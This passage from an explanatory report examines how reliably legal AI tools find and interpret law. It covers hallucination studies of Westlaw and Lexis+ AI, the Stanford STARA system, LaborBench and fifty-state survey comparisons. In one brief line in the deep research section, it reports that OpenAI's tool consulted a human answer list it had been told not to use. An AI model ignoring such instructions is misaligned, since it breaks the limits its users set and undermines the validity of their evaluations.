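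One error by Westlaw's tool shows why these statements are hard to catch. The tool's answer cited a paragraph in Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure as making certain filing deadlines "jurisdictional", meaning that a court has no power to hear a late complaint. Rule 4007 is real and deals with those complaints, but it contains no such paragraph. The claim seems to have come from a 1996 bankruptcy decision that the search had found. That decision is probably no longer good law, because the Supreme Court held in 2004 that deadlines under a closely related rule are not jurisdictional.

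The tools did best on questions with a false premise. When a question assumed that careless government action can violate the right to due process, Lexis+ AI answered that only intentional action can, and cited cases. Agreeing with a user's mistake contributed to 6% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and none of Westlaw's. The scoring raised these results slightly, because only on these questions did a refusal count as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources.

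### The vendors' objections

LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, had said its assistant did not make up facts. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters disputed the study, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a lawyer's post on a legal research site. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower rate than the study found.

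The first version of the study also left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Magesh and colleagues say that Thomson Reuters refused them access three times and granted it only after the first results came out. They added the tool at the end of May 2024 (Stanford HAI, *AI on Trial*, 2024), and it had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

Part of the dispute is about what "hallucination" means. LexisNexis's promise concerned links, each of which leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues reply that, by this definition, a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* for every question and still be hallucination-free. Their definition is better for judging a claim that existing law covers a risk, because the claim is wrong if the cited law does not apply, even if that law is real.

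The researchers concede that their questions are harder than the average question lawyers ask, and that their results do not estimate how often the tools make errors in everyday use. They chose hard questions because those are the ones that need research, and because they wanted to test the companies' advertising. Only the companies know what their customers ask. According to LLRX, the companies say their internal figures are better but have not published them.

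The results are old, as the companies say. The team tested the products between March and May 2024. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon afterwards, and Thomson Reuters launched a new version of its CoCounsel assistant in August 2025. The 17% and 33% figures show that search did not eliminate hallucinations in 2024, but they do not measure the error rates of current products.

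### What researchers have measured since

Independent tests of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out, so their results can't be combined into a single trend from 2024 to now. For example, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested Westlaw's and Lexis's tools for surveying state law, a narrower task than answering any question a lawyer might ask.

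Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of citations were false for the early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, but the rate rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which are harder to check. These rates count only cases that do not exist or whose name and reference do not match, so they leave out real cases cited for the wrong point. OpenAI has released much stronger models since.

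Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, built eight systems that search either the GDPR or Luxembourg's civil code before answering. Depending on the system, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence did not support. These figures are rough. The study also gives a strict rate, which counts only claims that the evidence contradicts and so should never be higher than the first rate, but for the system with the 8% result it was almost 17%.

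False premises caused more trouble for the systems in this study than for the commercial tools. One question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems answered as though it did. On GDPR questions that a legal expert wrote for the study, GPT-5 with a keyword search made unsupported claims in 31% of its answers to false-premise questions, compared with 16% for general questions. Only 26 questions had false premises, and the study tested no commercial products, so this does not show that Westlaw or Lexis has got worse.

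In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, criticised a lawyer in *U.S. v. Farris* over a brief that his staff had prepared with CoCounsel. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. These counts show that the problem persists, but they do not give an error rate because nobody counts the filings in which lawyers used AI and made no mistake.

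### What retrieval fixes

Retrieval helps most by reducing citations to invented law. A tool that links each citation to a document in its own collection cannot easily link to one that does not exist. Retrieval can also supply recent or obscure statutes that barely appeared in the model's training data, and it gives the model grounds to reject a false premise, as Lexis+ AI did.

Legal research tools can retrieve the wrong text. Lexis+ AI answered a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, from a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. When asked about the opinions of Luther Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case by a different judge. Search systems like this rank passages by similarity, so they can return something even when nothing relevant exists. If no law covers a risk, the search may still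 give the model the most similar-sounding provision.

Magesh and colleagues traced the likely causes of each tool's hallucinations, and one answer could have several. Poor search results contributed to 47% of the hallucinations in Lexis+ AI, and law that did not apply, such as outdated law or law from another jurisdiction, contributed to 38%. In Westlaw's tool, reasoning errors contributed to 61%, often when the search had found relevant material. A better search engine would therefore help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw. Das and colleagues tested the same model, GPT-5, with two search methods and found that it made unsupported claims in 20% of its GDPR answers with a keyword search and 36% with a search that matches by meaning.

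Retrieval also does not show a model which law is still in force unless the collection records repeals, court rulings and which documents override others. Westlaw marks overruled cases with a red flag, and its tool seemed to leave these cases out of its citations while still repeating what they said. This way of handling outdated law may have made it harder to spot, because readers got a false statement with no source to check.

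A second system can check citations before anyone relies on them. Alrajeh suggests looking up every article number in the official text before showing an answer, which takes little computing and would catch invented articles. Liu and colleagues planted errors in legal briefs, including real cases cited for the wrong point, and asked models to find them. GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of the bad citations, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 55.0%. If F1 was calculated in the usual way, precision was about 41%, so more than half of the citations it flagged were correct.

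### Guessing or abstaining

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of general factual knowledge, not of law. Among the questions a model does not answer correctly, its "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. In "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In October it had reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

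A model with a high rate can still give mostly correct answers, because the rate covers only the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gives false answers to 59% of the other 20, or about 12. Then 87% of its answers are right. Another model answers 50 correctly and gives false answers to 4% of the other 50, or two. Then 96% of its answers are right, but it leaves 48 questions unanswered. Either model's rate may differ on legal questions, especially when the model can search.

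Asking a model how sure it is does not help much in spotting its errors. In Alrajeh's test, the models rated their confidence in false citations at 0.91 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.95 for correct answers. Dahl and colleagues also found that the models they tested were overconfident, and that GPT-4 judged its own reliability worse than the weaker GPT-3.5 did.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes counting a model's refusal to answer as a failure when the law supplies an answer. A model that says it cannot give legal advice does not help someone who needs to know the deadline for an appeal.

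When an official asks whether existing law covers a risk, "I don't know" leaves the official to search elsewhere, while "no such provision exists" claims that the law has a gap. Alrajeh's prompt offered both replies, and the study scored either as correct when no article existed. The results therefore do not show how often the models correctly identified that there was no article and how often they were only unsure.

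## Finding every relevant provision in a legal code

A claim that no law covers a risk is only as reliable as the search behind it, and people have found it very hard to search a whole legal code. In 1982 the US Department of Justice tried to count the federal crimes. After two years its lawyers had only a rough guess of 3,000, and the official in charge later said that several lifetimes would not be enough to learn the true number. The crimes are scattered across the US Code, which arranges federal statutes by subject and contains about 33 million words.

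*What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) presents the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), a system built at Stanford University to find every relevant provision in a legal code. Ordinary legal research tools answer from a few retrieved passages, but STARA asks a language model the same yes-or-no question about every provision that might be relevant and lists each one that gets a yes.

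### How STARA searches

A program first splits the code into its smallest numbered units and records each one's place in the hierarchy of titles, chapters, sections and paragraphs. It then joins short neighbouring units and divides long ones, aiming for pieces of about 1,000 words. The researchers had found that pieces under 100 words often lacked context and that the model became unreliable on pieces over 2,000 words.

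Next, STARA attaches the text that a reader would need to understand each piece. For example, one paragraph of the US Code mentions cost savings from the transfer of agencies "to the Corporation". A general retrieval system supplied the paragraphs on either side, which do not explain what the Corporation is or why the paragraph lists savings. STARA supplied the headings above the paragraph, the definition of the Corporation (the US International Development Finance Corporation), and the opening words of the sentence, which require the President to send Congress a reorganisation plan. A model needs those opening words to tell that the paragraph describes part of a report that Congress requires.

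The researcher then describes what counts as relevant, with examples if they wish, and a model turns the description into detailed criteria. A keyword filter can cut the code down to several thousand candidates. This saves money but can remove relevant provisions before the model reads them. For example, a filter for "artificial intelligence" would remove the 1991 robocall statute. Researchers can turn the filter off and have the model read the whole code. Surani and colleagues also tried shortlisting provisions by similarity of meaning, but that method struggled to find all the relevant ones when there were thousands.

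Finally, the model (Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in these tests) reads each remaining provision with its attached context, decides whether it meets the criteria, and gives reasons. It also extracts details such as the penalty for a crime. The results include the provisions the model rejected, with its reasoning, so they provide the record needed to support a claim that the law has a gap.

### Tests against three human lists

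Surani and colleagues tested STARA against three lists that people had already compiled. The first was the 2024 edition of the House Clerk's annual list of reports that agencies and others must send to Congress, which cited 1,449 sections of the US Code. The second was a 2019 count of crimes by researchers at the Heritage Foundation and the Mercatus Center, who had searched the Code for stock phrases about fines and imprisonment. The third was the San Francisco City Attorney's list of the city's boards, commissions and committees, which had 111 entries after the team removed bodies that did not fit the city's definition.

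| Search | On the human list | Additional finds | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports required by Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 0.96 | 0.995 |
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 0.94 | 1.0 |

Recall here is the share of the human list that STARA also found. The team first removed provisions that were no longer in force, then read every apparent miss and dropped those that did not belong on the list. To estimate precision, they read 50 randomly chosen results from each search. A precision of 0.98 means that 49 of the 50 were right, but because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.89.

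Some of the additional finds must be wrong, and most of STARA's errors are probably among them, since people had already vetted the rest. At 94% precision, about nine of the 144 San Francisco results would be mistakes, a large share of the 33 additional finds there. The same calculation gives about 40 errors among the 514 new crimes and about 270 among the 5,365 new reporting provisions. Even excluding these errors, STARA found hundreds of crimes and thousands of reporting provisions that the human lists had missed.

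The recall figures are less reliable than they look because they count only provisions that people had already found. If the Heritage and Mercatus search and STARA's keyword filter both missed an oddly worded crime, the omission lowers neither figure. The researchers acknowledge that the two kinds of search may share blind spots. The 0.998 therefore mainly measures how well STARA finds crimes written in the usual language.

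The team also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. With only raw statutory text and basic instructions, the model had a recall of 0.990 on federal crimes but a precision of 0.58. Adding context and better instructions raised precision to 0.98. Surani and colleagues suggest that provisions that look like crimes are easy to spot but hard to tell apart from civil penalties. They warn that other searches may not follow this pattern. A search for law that covers a new risk probably won't, because nothing in the 1991 statute looks like a rule about voice cloning.

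Finding a provision is also easier than describing it. The full system gave a complete and correct account of the offence, its severity and its penalty for only 76% of a sample of crimes, so a reader relying on its summaries would often have the right section but an incomplete or mistaken understanding of it.

The researchers compared STARA with two city employees who searched part of San Francisco's municipal code by hand for commissions. In about two hours, one employee found 21 of the 35 known commissions in that part and the other found 30. STARA searched the whole code and 15,833 city resolutions in 20 minutes, for less than a dollar of computing. The researchers estimated that the same work by hand would cost about $3,000.

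### Deep research tools on federal crimes

Surani and colleagues tested three other products on the federal crimes search. Two were Google's and OpenAI's "deep research" tools, which search the web on their own and write long reports. The third was Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys, which finds laws across many jurisdictions.

| Tool | Recall | Precision | Provisions listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 0.998 | 0.98 | 1,983 |
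| Google's Gemini Deep Research | 0.144 | 0.890 | 282 |
| Westlaw's survey tool | 0.072 | 0.415 | 113 |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 0.044 | 0.881 | 84 |

The comparison gave the rival tools some advantages. Each ran three times, and the table gives the run with the highest recall. The researchers also counted any provision as correct if STARA or the human list included it. They told the deep research tools not to consult the human list, and excluded runs in which OpenAI's tool did so anyway. Westlaw's figure of 113 appears to count only correct results, since its recall implies about 106 matches with the human list. Stanford RegLab, which built STARA, reports in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that Westlaw's tool also returned 121 provisions that do not exist.

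Gemini's precision was 0.890, so a lawyer who checked its citations would have found most of them correct. Its recall was 0.144, so it found roughly 212 of the 1,469 known provisions. Checking the citations could not have revealed that it missed about six in seven.

In a hypothetical case, an official thinks it equally likely that exactly one federal provision covers a risk and that none does, then asks such a tool and gets the answer "I found no law on this". If the tool finds a relevant provision only 14.4% of the time, it will return that answer in 85.6% of the cases where the provision exists and in all the cases where it doesn't. The answer therefore lowers the chance that a provision exists only from 50% to 0.856 / (0.856 + 1), or 46%. With STARA's recall of 0.998, the same answer would lower it to about 0.2%.

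The 46% figure probably understates how well the tools would do on a narrow question. The test required a list of well over a thousand provisions, and Stanford RegLab says the deep research tools seem to have limited breadth and struggle when a task needs hundreds of sources. A question about one kind of conduct might need only two or three, and a tool could do much better on it. But the test doesn't support concluding that the law has a gap just because a deep research tool finds no relevant provision.

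The rival products were 2025 versions, and later tests don't show how much better their successors are. Newer models do better on Legal Research Bench, but that test does not require complete lists. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) compared STARA with Westlaw's and LexisNexis's survey tools on state unemployment law. STARA again did best, but the comparison left out the deep research products. The 0.144 is therefore dated, but no newer figure for the same task has been published.

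### San Francisco's reporting duties

San Francisco used STARA to revise its laws. *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of the city's code and resolutions, about 16 million words, for every report that city law requires. The search produced a list of 528. City Attorney David Chiu said the code is so long that his office would probably never have attempted the project without the tool.

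The City Attorney's staff reviewed the findings by hand and asked departments which reports were obsolete or duplicated others. One provision required the public works director to report on newspaper racks every two years. In June 2025 Chiu proposed deleting or merging 174 reports, 36% of those open to amendment, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney Introduces Legislation to Modernize Municipal Code with Technology* (2025).

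The city's elected supervisors treated the result as more than a cleanup. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, reported in June that Supervisor Myrna Melgar thought most of the changes removed outdated requirements, but asked whether the city should stop tracking whether women are paid the same as men. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the ordinance deleted one-off reports and those of defunct departments, but also reduced how many reports departments must write and how often. Critics complained that the public had little part in the decision. Mission Local reported that the supervisors passed the 362-page ordinance in July by 7 votes to 4, over objections that it was too broad for a single vote and weakened reporting on surveillance.

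These objections concern which duties to keep, and nobody in these accounts disputes that STARA identified them correctly. A statute's wording can establish that a department must report on surveillance technology, but whether the report is still worth writing is a political question. The departments the City Attorney consulted were the ones that had to write the reports.

### Reporting duties in fifty states

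The Stanford group then searched the codes of all fifty states, which total more than 500 million words. *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States* (Ho, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) identifies 41,925 provisions that may contain 47,305 reporting duties. A provision counted if it required a state executive body to submit a substantial written report to the state legislature, another executive body or the public. A keyword search for "report" would have caught a Kentucky law under which an official "shall report to the secretary". STARA rejected it because it only identifies the official's superior.

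The researchers measured recall against California's own database of agency reports. They excluded reports whose legal basis was missing from their copy of the code and reports from senders outside their definition, which left 1,831. STARA missed 142 of these. The keyword filter removed 27, and the model rejected the other 115, mostly because the database defined reports more broadly. If all 142 count as errors, recall was 92.2%.

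A looser definition and a wider filter raised recall to 97.1%, but this search flagged more than 14,000 possible reports in California, many of them routine exchanges of information, compared with about 3,800 from the narrower search. State officials had already complained that earlier lists were too long, so the researchers kept the narrower search for all fifty states. The narrower search suits an agency looking for paperwork to cut, but someone who wants to claim that no law exists should accept thousands of false leads to avoid missing one provision. In the official's calculation above, a recall of 92.2% would leave a 7% chance that a provision exists after a search that found nothing.

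This project also used a weaker version of STARA, without the attached definitions, cross-references and parent provisions that had improved precision on federal crimes. Outside California, the team checked only 200 provisions by hand, from five states. STARA flagged 15 of them, one wrongly, and arguably missed another that it should have flagged. This sample is too small to show whether STARA's accuracy holds from state to state.

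STARA evaluated one section at a time, so it could not detect that another section had repealed a duty. The text of a code also does not show how courts have ruled on it. New York's code still requires an annual report on measures against "subversive" teachers, although the Supreme Court found the requirement unconstitutional in 1967.

Some binding duties are not in a code. Maryland's legislative library catalogued 1,503 reports for fiscal year 2023, while STARA found 1,330 reporting duties in the state's code. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to repeat filings, reports by local governments, and duties that come from regulations, budget committees or laws that the state never added to its code. Pennsylvania's Public School Code of 1949 is binding law, yet the state has never fully moved it into its consolidated statutes. Stanford RegLab says STARA can also search federal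 regulations, but its list of covered texts does not include court opinions.

State officials decided what to do with the lists. In July 2026 New York's governor ordered agencies to review outdated rules and reports, and California is using the data to turn some paper reports into online dashboards, according to *How AI is helping states cut through decades of red tape*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Staff at four Maryland agencies marked nearly 20% of their reports for removal or merger. They defended others for reasons not found in the state's statutes. For example, one forestry report keeps Maryland eligible for federal money.

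## Comparing unemployment insurance law across the US states

Few states keep a list of reporting duties to check STARA against. Unemployment insurance offers a better test, because lawyers at the US Department of Labor compare every state's law each year. Stanford researchers have turned the lawyers' comparison into LaborBench, a set of questions about whether each state's law has a given feature. For example, one question is whether a state forgives a debt when its own agency overpaid a claimant by mistake.

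To answer "yes", a model needs a provision that is in force, applies in that state and has the effect in question, so the task is close to judging whether existing law covers a risk. It is easier, though, because the question names both the feature and the area of law, while an official worried about a new risk may not know which part of the code to check.

### From a government comparison to yes-or-no questions

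Unemployment insurance pays cash benefits to people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. Congress sets the framework in the Federal Unemployment Tax Act (FUTA), and each state writes its own statute within it. State laws therefore cover the same matters, often in nearly the same words, but differ on details that determine who gets paid. To compare them, about half a dozen Labor Department lawyers spend roughly six months working through the statutes and regulations, then publish the results in some 200 pages of tables.

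Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, built LaborBench from the 86 tables in the 2023 edition. Each column became a question, and each row supplied a state's name and the correct answer. For instance, a column on tax withholding became a question about whether claimants in a given state can choose to have state income tax taken out of their benefits. This produced 3,700 questions, some with yes-or-no answers and others with numbers or text. With each question, the model receives the explanatory text printed before the table.

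Hariri and Ho used only yes-or-no questions in their experiments. They took those the tables already supplied and made 1,272 more from 20 tables, many of which list only some of the states. One such table lists the states that define "employer" differently from FUTA. They asked about every state, and marked "yes" as correct for those in the table and "no" for the rest. This assumes that when a state is missing from a table, its law lacks the feature.

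They also compiled StateCodes, a collection of state law for the models to search. It contains the statutes of all 50 states (about 488 million words) and the regulations of 45 states (another 268 million). The texts date from 2023, to match the Department's answers.

### What search changed in the first study

Hariri and Ho tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Most were small, cheap models even then, and their scores are now out of date. The more lasting result is the effect of retrieval on the two kinds of error. For each question, a search through the unemployment provisions in StateCodes returned the five passages that best matched it, and the model received the full sections containing them.

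On average, retrieval raised accuracy from 0.536 to 0.656. Recall rose much more, from 0.515 to 0.806, while precision rose only from 0.452 to 0.567. With retrieval, the models found most of the features that state laws had, but more than 40% of their "yes" answers were wrong.

With a search tool from OpenAI, GPT-4o mini had an accuracy of 0.650, a precision of 0.555 and a recall of 0.889. About 45% of its "yes" answers were therefore wrong, and it missed about 11% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes".

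- Correct "yes" answers make up 0.889*y* of all answers.
- Misses make up the remaining 0.111*y*.
- For every 0.555 correct "yes" answers there are 0.445 wrong ones, so wrong "yes" answers make up 0.889*y* × 0.445 / 0.555 = 0.713*y*.
- All errors together make up 0.824*y*, and they must equal 0.350, so *y* is about 0.42.

Out of 100 questions, about 42 should get a "yes" and 58 a "no". GPT-4o mini correctly said "yes" to about 38 of the 42. It also wrongly said "yes" to about 30 of the 58, slightly more than half of the cases where the state's law lacked the feature. Its "no" answers were more reliable, with about 27 of 32 correct.

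The same calculation for GPT-4o mini without search gives about 10 misses and 39 wrong "yes" answers per 100 questions, so search halved its misses but removed only about a quarter of its wrong "yes" answers. Averaged over all the models, misses fell from about 20 per 100 questions to 8 with search, while wrong "yes" answers stayed at about 26 because they fell for some models and rose for others. Without search, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered "no" to almost everything and found only 11% of the true "yes" cases. With search, it answered "yes" much more often, both rightly and wrongly.

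Hariri and Ho conclude that retrieval helps a model recognize that a relevant provision exists much more than it helps the model judge what the provision does. This is plausible, since every state has an unemployment statute for the search to return. Retrieval still had a large benefit. Answering "no" to every question would have scored about 58%, better than the models' average without search.

If GPT-4o mini kept the same recall and false positive rate on a question where only 10% of states had a relevant law, its precision would be 16%, so about five in six of its "yes" answers would be wrong.

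Gemini made Colorado's definition of an employer look different from the federal one, although the two match. Under the Federal Unemployment Tax Act (FUTA), a business counts as an employer if it had at least one worker on 20 days in a year, each in a different week. Colorado's statute uses almost the same words, but Gemini gave the Colorado threshold as 20 days and the federal one as 20 weeks.

Shorthand in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2021) may have contributed to the error. A table heading refers to the "20 weeks/$1,500 rule", although the text above it explains that one day of work in each week is enough. The table does not list Colorado among the states that differ from this rule. A lawyer who knew the rule would read the heading correctly, but a model that compared it with Colorado's "twenty days" could easily treat the two as different.

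Hariri and Ho checked 30 answers by hand to find out whether search or reading was the weaker part. The search had returned the right provision for 93% of them, but the model cited it in only 73%. Even when the citation was right, the answer was right only 79% of the time. Thirty answers are too few for exact rates, but they suggest that most of the errors arose after the search.

In a variant of the experiment, the researchers asked each model to name the passage that supported its answer and to answer "no" if none seemed relevant. The models found nothing relevant for almost a fifth of the questions. On those questions, they recognised only 12% of the cases where the state's law did have the feature. A model's report that it found no relevant provision is therefore weak evidence that none exists, as with the deep research tools and federal crimes.

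### Differences between states

Scores also varied from state to state. With retrieval, the average F1 score ranged from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas. Without retrieval, it ranged from 0.32 for Louisiana to 0.59 for Mississippi. Retrieval raised California's score by only 0.05 but Idaho's by 0.30.

Part of this spread has little to do with how well the models read each state's law. LaborBench has only a few dozen yes-or-no questions per state, so a handful of hard ones can change a state's score. F1 also rises with the share of features that a state's law has. A model that answered "yes" to every question would score 0.46 in a state with 30% of the features and 0.75 in a state with 60%.

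Hariri and Ho found that smaller states tended to gain more from retrieval. One possible reason is that the models had seen less about those states' laws in training, though the study did not test this. None of the 2,970 other measures of state politics and institutions they examined reliably predicted the gains. An official in Virginia therefore can't tell from a national average how well a model will do on Virginia law, or from the state's general characteristics whether retrieval will help.

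### Three survey tools compared

In March 2026, Afane and colleagues published a test of STARA and the survey features of Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, three tools that compare statutes across many states. The owners of Westlaw and Lexis+ advertise fifty-state comparisons in minutes. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions of 40 types from LaborBench.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Wrong "yes" answers |
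|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 83% | 0.76 | 0.87 | 181 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 0.69 | 0.29 | 97 |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 0.50 | 0.91 | 596 |

These scores use the Labor Department's answers as the reference. The figures for each tool again imply that about 42% of the correct answers were "yes". Westlaw AI therefore did no better than a tool that always answered "no", and Lexis+ AI did only six points better.

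The two commercial tools had similar accuracy but made opposite errors. Westlaw AI found nearly all the features that state laws had, but its answer was "yes" in more than half of the cases where the correct answer was "no". Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the features. Someone who asked both tools how many states had a certain rule would probably get a number far too high from Westlaw AI and far too low from Lexis+ AI.

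The tools differed widely on which states offer an alternative base period. To decide whether someone qualifies for benefits, a state adds up the person's wages over a base period, usually the first four of the last five completed quarters. An alternative base period gives people who fail that test a second chance, typically by counting more recent wages. The Department listed 38 states that offer one. Westlaw AI answered "yes" for 49 states, and the only state it left out, South Dakota, is one of the 38. Lexis+ AI found 15 of the 38, and STARA found 35.

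Some of Westlaw AI's errors may come from its limit of 300 characters per question, compared with 5,000 for Lexis+ AI. For a question on farm workers, STARA and Lexis+ AI received more than 1,500 characters of definitions, and Westlaw AI received a few short sentences. In one pair of prompts that Afane and colleagues print as equivalent, the long version is about drug and alcohol rules, while the short one is about whether a state looks beyond a worker's last employer in cases of gross misconduct. If the researchers used that short prompt, they marked Westlaw AI on a question they had not asked it. That mismatch would not explain 596 wrong answers, but it is a reason not to treat 58% as exact.

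Lexis+ AI's answers also depended on how the user ran the search. The researchers asked it 24 questions twice, once as part of a survey of all states and once for three states at a time. Half of the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% in the full survey to 83% in the three-state searches. Westlaw AI's answers did not change, but it answered "yes" to all 24 questions both times, and seven of those answers were wrong.

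STARA was about 11 percentage points more accurate than the best combination in the first study, which reached 71.6%. Afane and colleagues report 66% for what they call the best system in that study, but this figure matches the study's average over all its systems with retrieval.

STARA was accurate but far slower than the commercial products. It took about 16 hours to run five questions across all fifty states, and the whole test took days. That is still much faster than six months of work by a team of lawyers.

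### How the tools misread the law

Many wrong "yes" answers were based on real provisions about something similar. One question asked whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits, which requires a law linking the two programmes. For Alaska, Westlaw AI answered "yes" and cited four provisions. They dealt with child support, arrangements with other states, overpaid unemployment benefits, and the food stamp programme's own debt collection. None of them allows the deduction. Its explanation was that the child support rule "demonstrates the state's ability" to deduct money when a law authorises it, but this doesn't show that any law authorises deductions for food stamps.

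STARA made a similar mistake for Michigan, where it treated a provision on sharing information with the federal food stamp agency as permission to take money. For Wyoming, it found that the law lets a state commission define the base period differently by regulation, and counted this as an alternative base period, although the statute itself did not create one. Officials could easily make the same mistake when judging whether existing law covers a new risk, since many statutes authorise an agency to regulate a matter that it has never regulated.

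Westlaw AI's answer for Tennessee misstated a provision and included made-up details. The question was whether employers can make voluntary payments to lower their unemployment tax rate. The answer was that they can, within 120 days of the start of the rate year, and that the state does not normally refund the money. The cited section is real, but it contains nothing about voluntary payments, a deadline or refunds. The false details made the answer look as if it came from a close reading of the statute.

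Models also have trouble with narrow exceptions. Under Utah law, when the agency overpays someone by its own mistake, the state cannot recover its legal costs from that person, but the person must still repay the benefits. A model that considers only the exception would wrongly report that Utah forgives the debt.

Expired rules account for many of the 44 answers that Afane and colleagues classed as STARA's reasoning errors. State codes often keep an old rule alongside its replacement. Michigan's code still contains a formula for people whose benefit year began before October 2000, and Indiana's has one for claims filed before July 2012. STARA reported both with their dates, and the researchers marked both answers wrong. The researchers are partly to blame, because the question did not specify whether an expired rule should count. But an official who asks whether the law covers a risk wants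 to know about current law, and would have to notice the date in the answer to see that the rule had expired.

In two more cases STARA cited a provision from the wrong state. It also missed 69 features that the Department had listed, 24 of them on two questions. These were whether a person may look only for part-time work and whether the state covers more nonprofit employers than federal law requires. Afane and colleagues mainly blame STARA's keyword filters, which removed provisions with unusual wording.

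Other misses arose because STARA searched only statutes. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada the rule on part-time work is in regulations or agency policy, which the Department's lawyers had read.

### Omissions by the government's lawyers

STARA gave 181 "yes" answers that were marked wrong against the Department's comparison. The researchers checked these against the statutes and decided that 135 were right, because the state's law had the feature and the comparison had left it out. The other 46 were STARA's mistakes.

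For example, the Department recorded that California forgives overpayments only for financial hardship, but California's code also lets the state forgive a debt when the person was not at fault and recovery would be unfair, or when the employer induced the overpayment. For five states, the comparison also left out self-employment programmes, which let people collect benefits while starting a business. Two of these states were running programmes, and two only had a law allowing them. The fifth, Minnesota, had a programme under another name that the researchers judged equivalent. The comparison had the most omissions for Michigan, with nine among 31 questions.

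Afane and colleagues suggest several reasons for the omissions. States use different words for the same idea, and the relevant text may be in a definition or a cross-reference. Keyword searches miss unusual wording, and anyone reading fifty codes will overlook something.

Some of the omissions probably also result from how Hariri and Ho built the yes-or-no questions. The largest group concerned the reasons for which states forgive overpayments. In its *Overpayments* chapter, the U.S. Department of Labor introduces the table of these reasons as listing "some of the reasons" that states may have. An empty cell therefore need not mean "no", but LaborBench scored it as "no". A note in the chapter does name ten states and Puerto Rico as having no such provisions. In the 2021 edition, the department also warned readers that the comparison was not an official interpretation of state law and asked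 states to send corrections.

Correcting the 135 answers raises STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92% and its precision from 0.76 to 0.94. Recall barely changes, from 0.87 to 0.89. The study's own error counts imply slightly higher accuracy, about 85% before the correction and 93% after.

After the same correction, the Department's comparison was wrong on at least 135 of 1,647 questions, so its accuracy was at most about 92%, roughly the same as STARA's. All of the comparison's known errors are missed features, while STARA's errors after the correction are 46 wrong "yes" answers and 69 misses. Scored against the original answers, a perfect system would have had a measured accuracy of 92% and a precision of about 83%.

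The 92% is not comparable with the commercial tools' scores, because Afane and colleagues did not correct those. A full correction would credit Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI for features they found and the Department overlooked, but would also count against them any features that they and the Department both missed. Lexis+ AI answered "no" so often that its accuracy might well fall. On the three questions where the researchers checked every tool, 7 of STARA's 9 apparent errors turned out to be correct, compared with 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 for Westlaw AI. The fairest comparison is still the uncorrected one, in which STARA leads by 19 and 25 points.

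The corrected score also warrants some caution, because the group that built STARA ran the study and does not mention any check by outside lawyers. Some of the corrections depend on how one reads the question, as with Minnesota's programme. But the researchers cite the provisions behind their examples, so readers can look them up, and California's statute plainly contains the grounds that the Department left out.

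The larger limitation is that the researchers reviewed only the questions on which STARA and the Department disagreed. If both overlooked a provision, STARA's "no" still counts as correct. STARA found 87% of the features that the Department had listed. If it also found 87% of those that the Department had missed, the 135 it found would imply a total of about 155, leaving roughly 20 that neither found. Counting these would lower STARA's accuracy by only about one point. The number that neither found is probably higher, though, because the two searches may tend to miss the same provisions, as with the count of federal crimes.

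## Deciding whether a statute's words reach a new case

A search system such as STARA can find a provision that may be relevant, but someone still has to decide whether its words cover the new case, as the FCC did with cloned voices. Some judges now ask language models questions like this, and researchers have tested how much weight the answers deserve.

### No vehicles in the park

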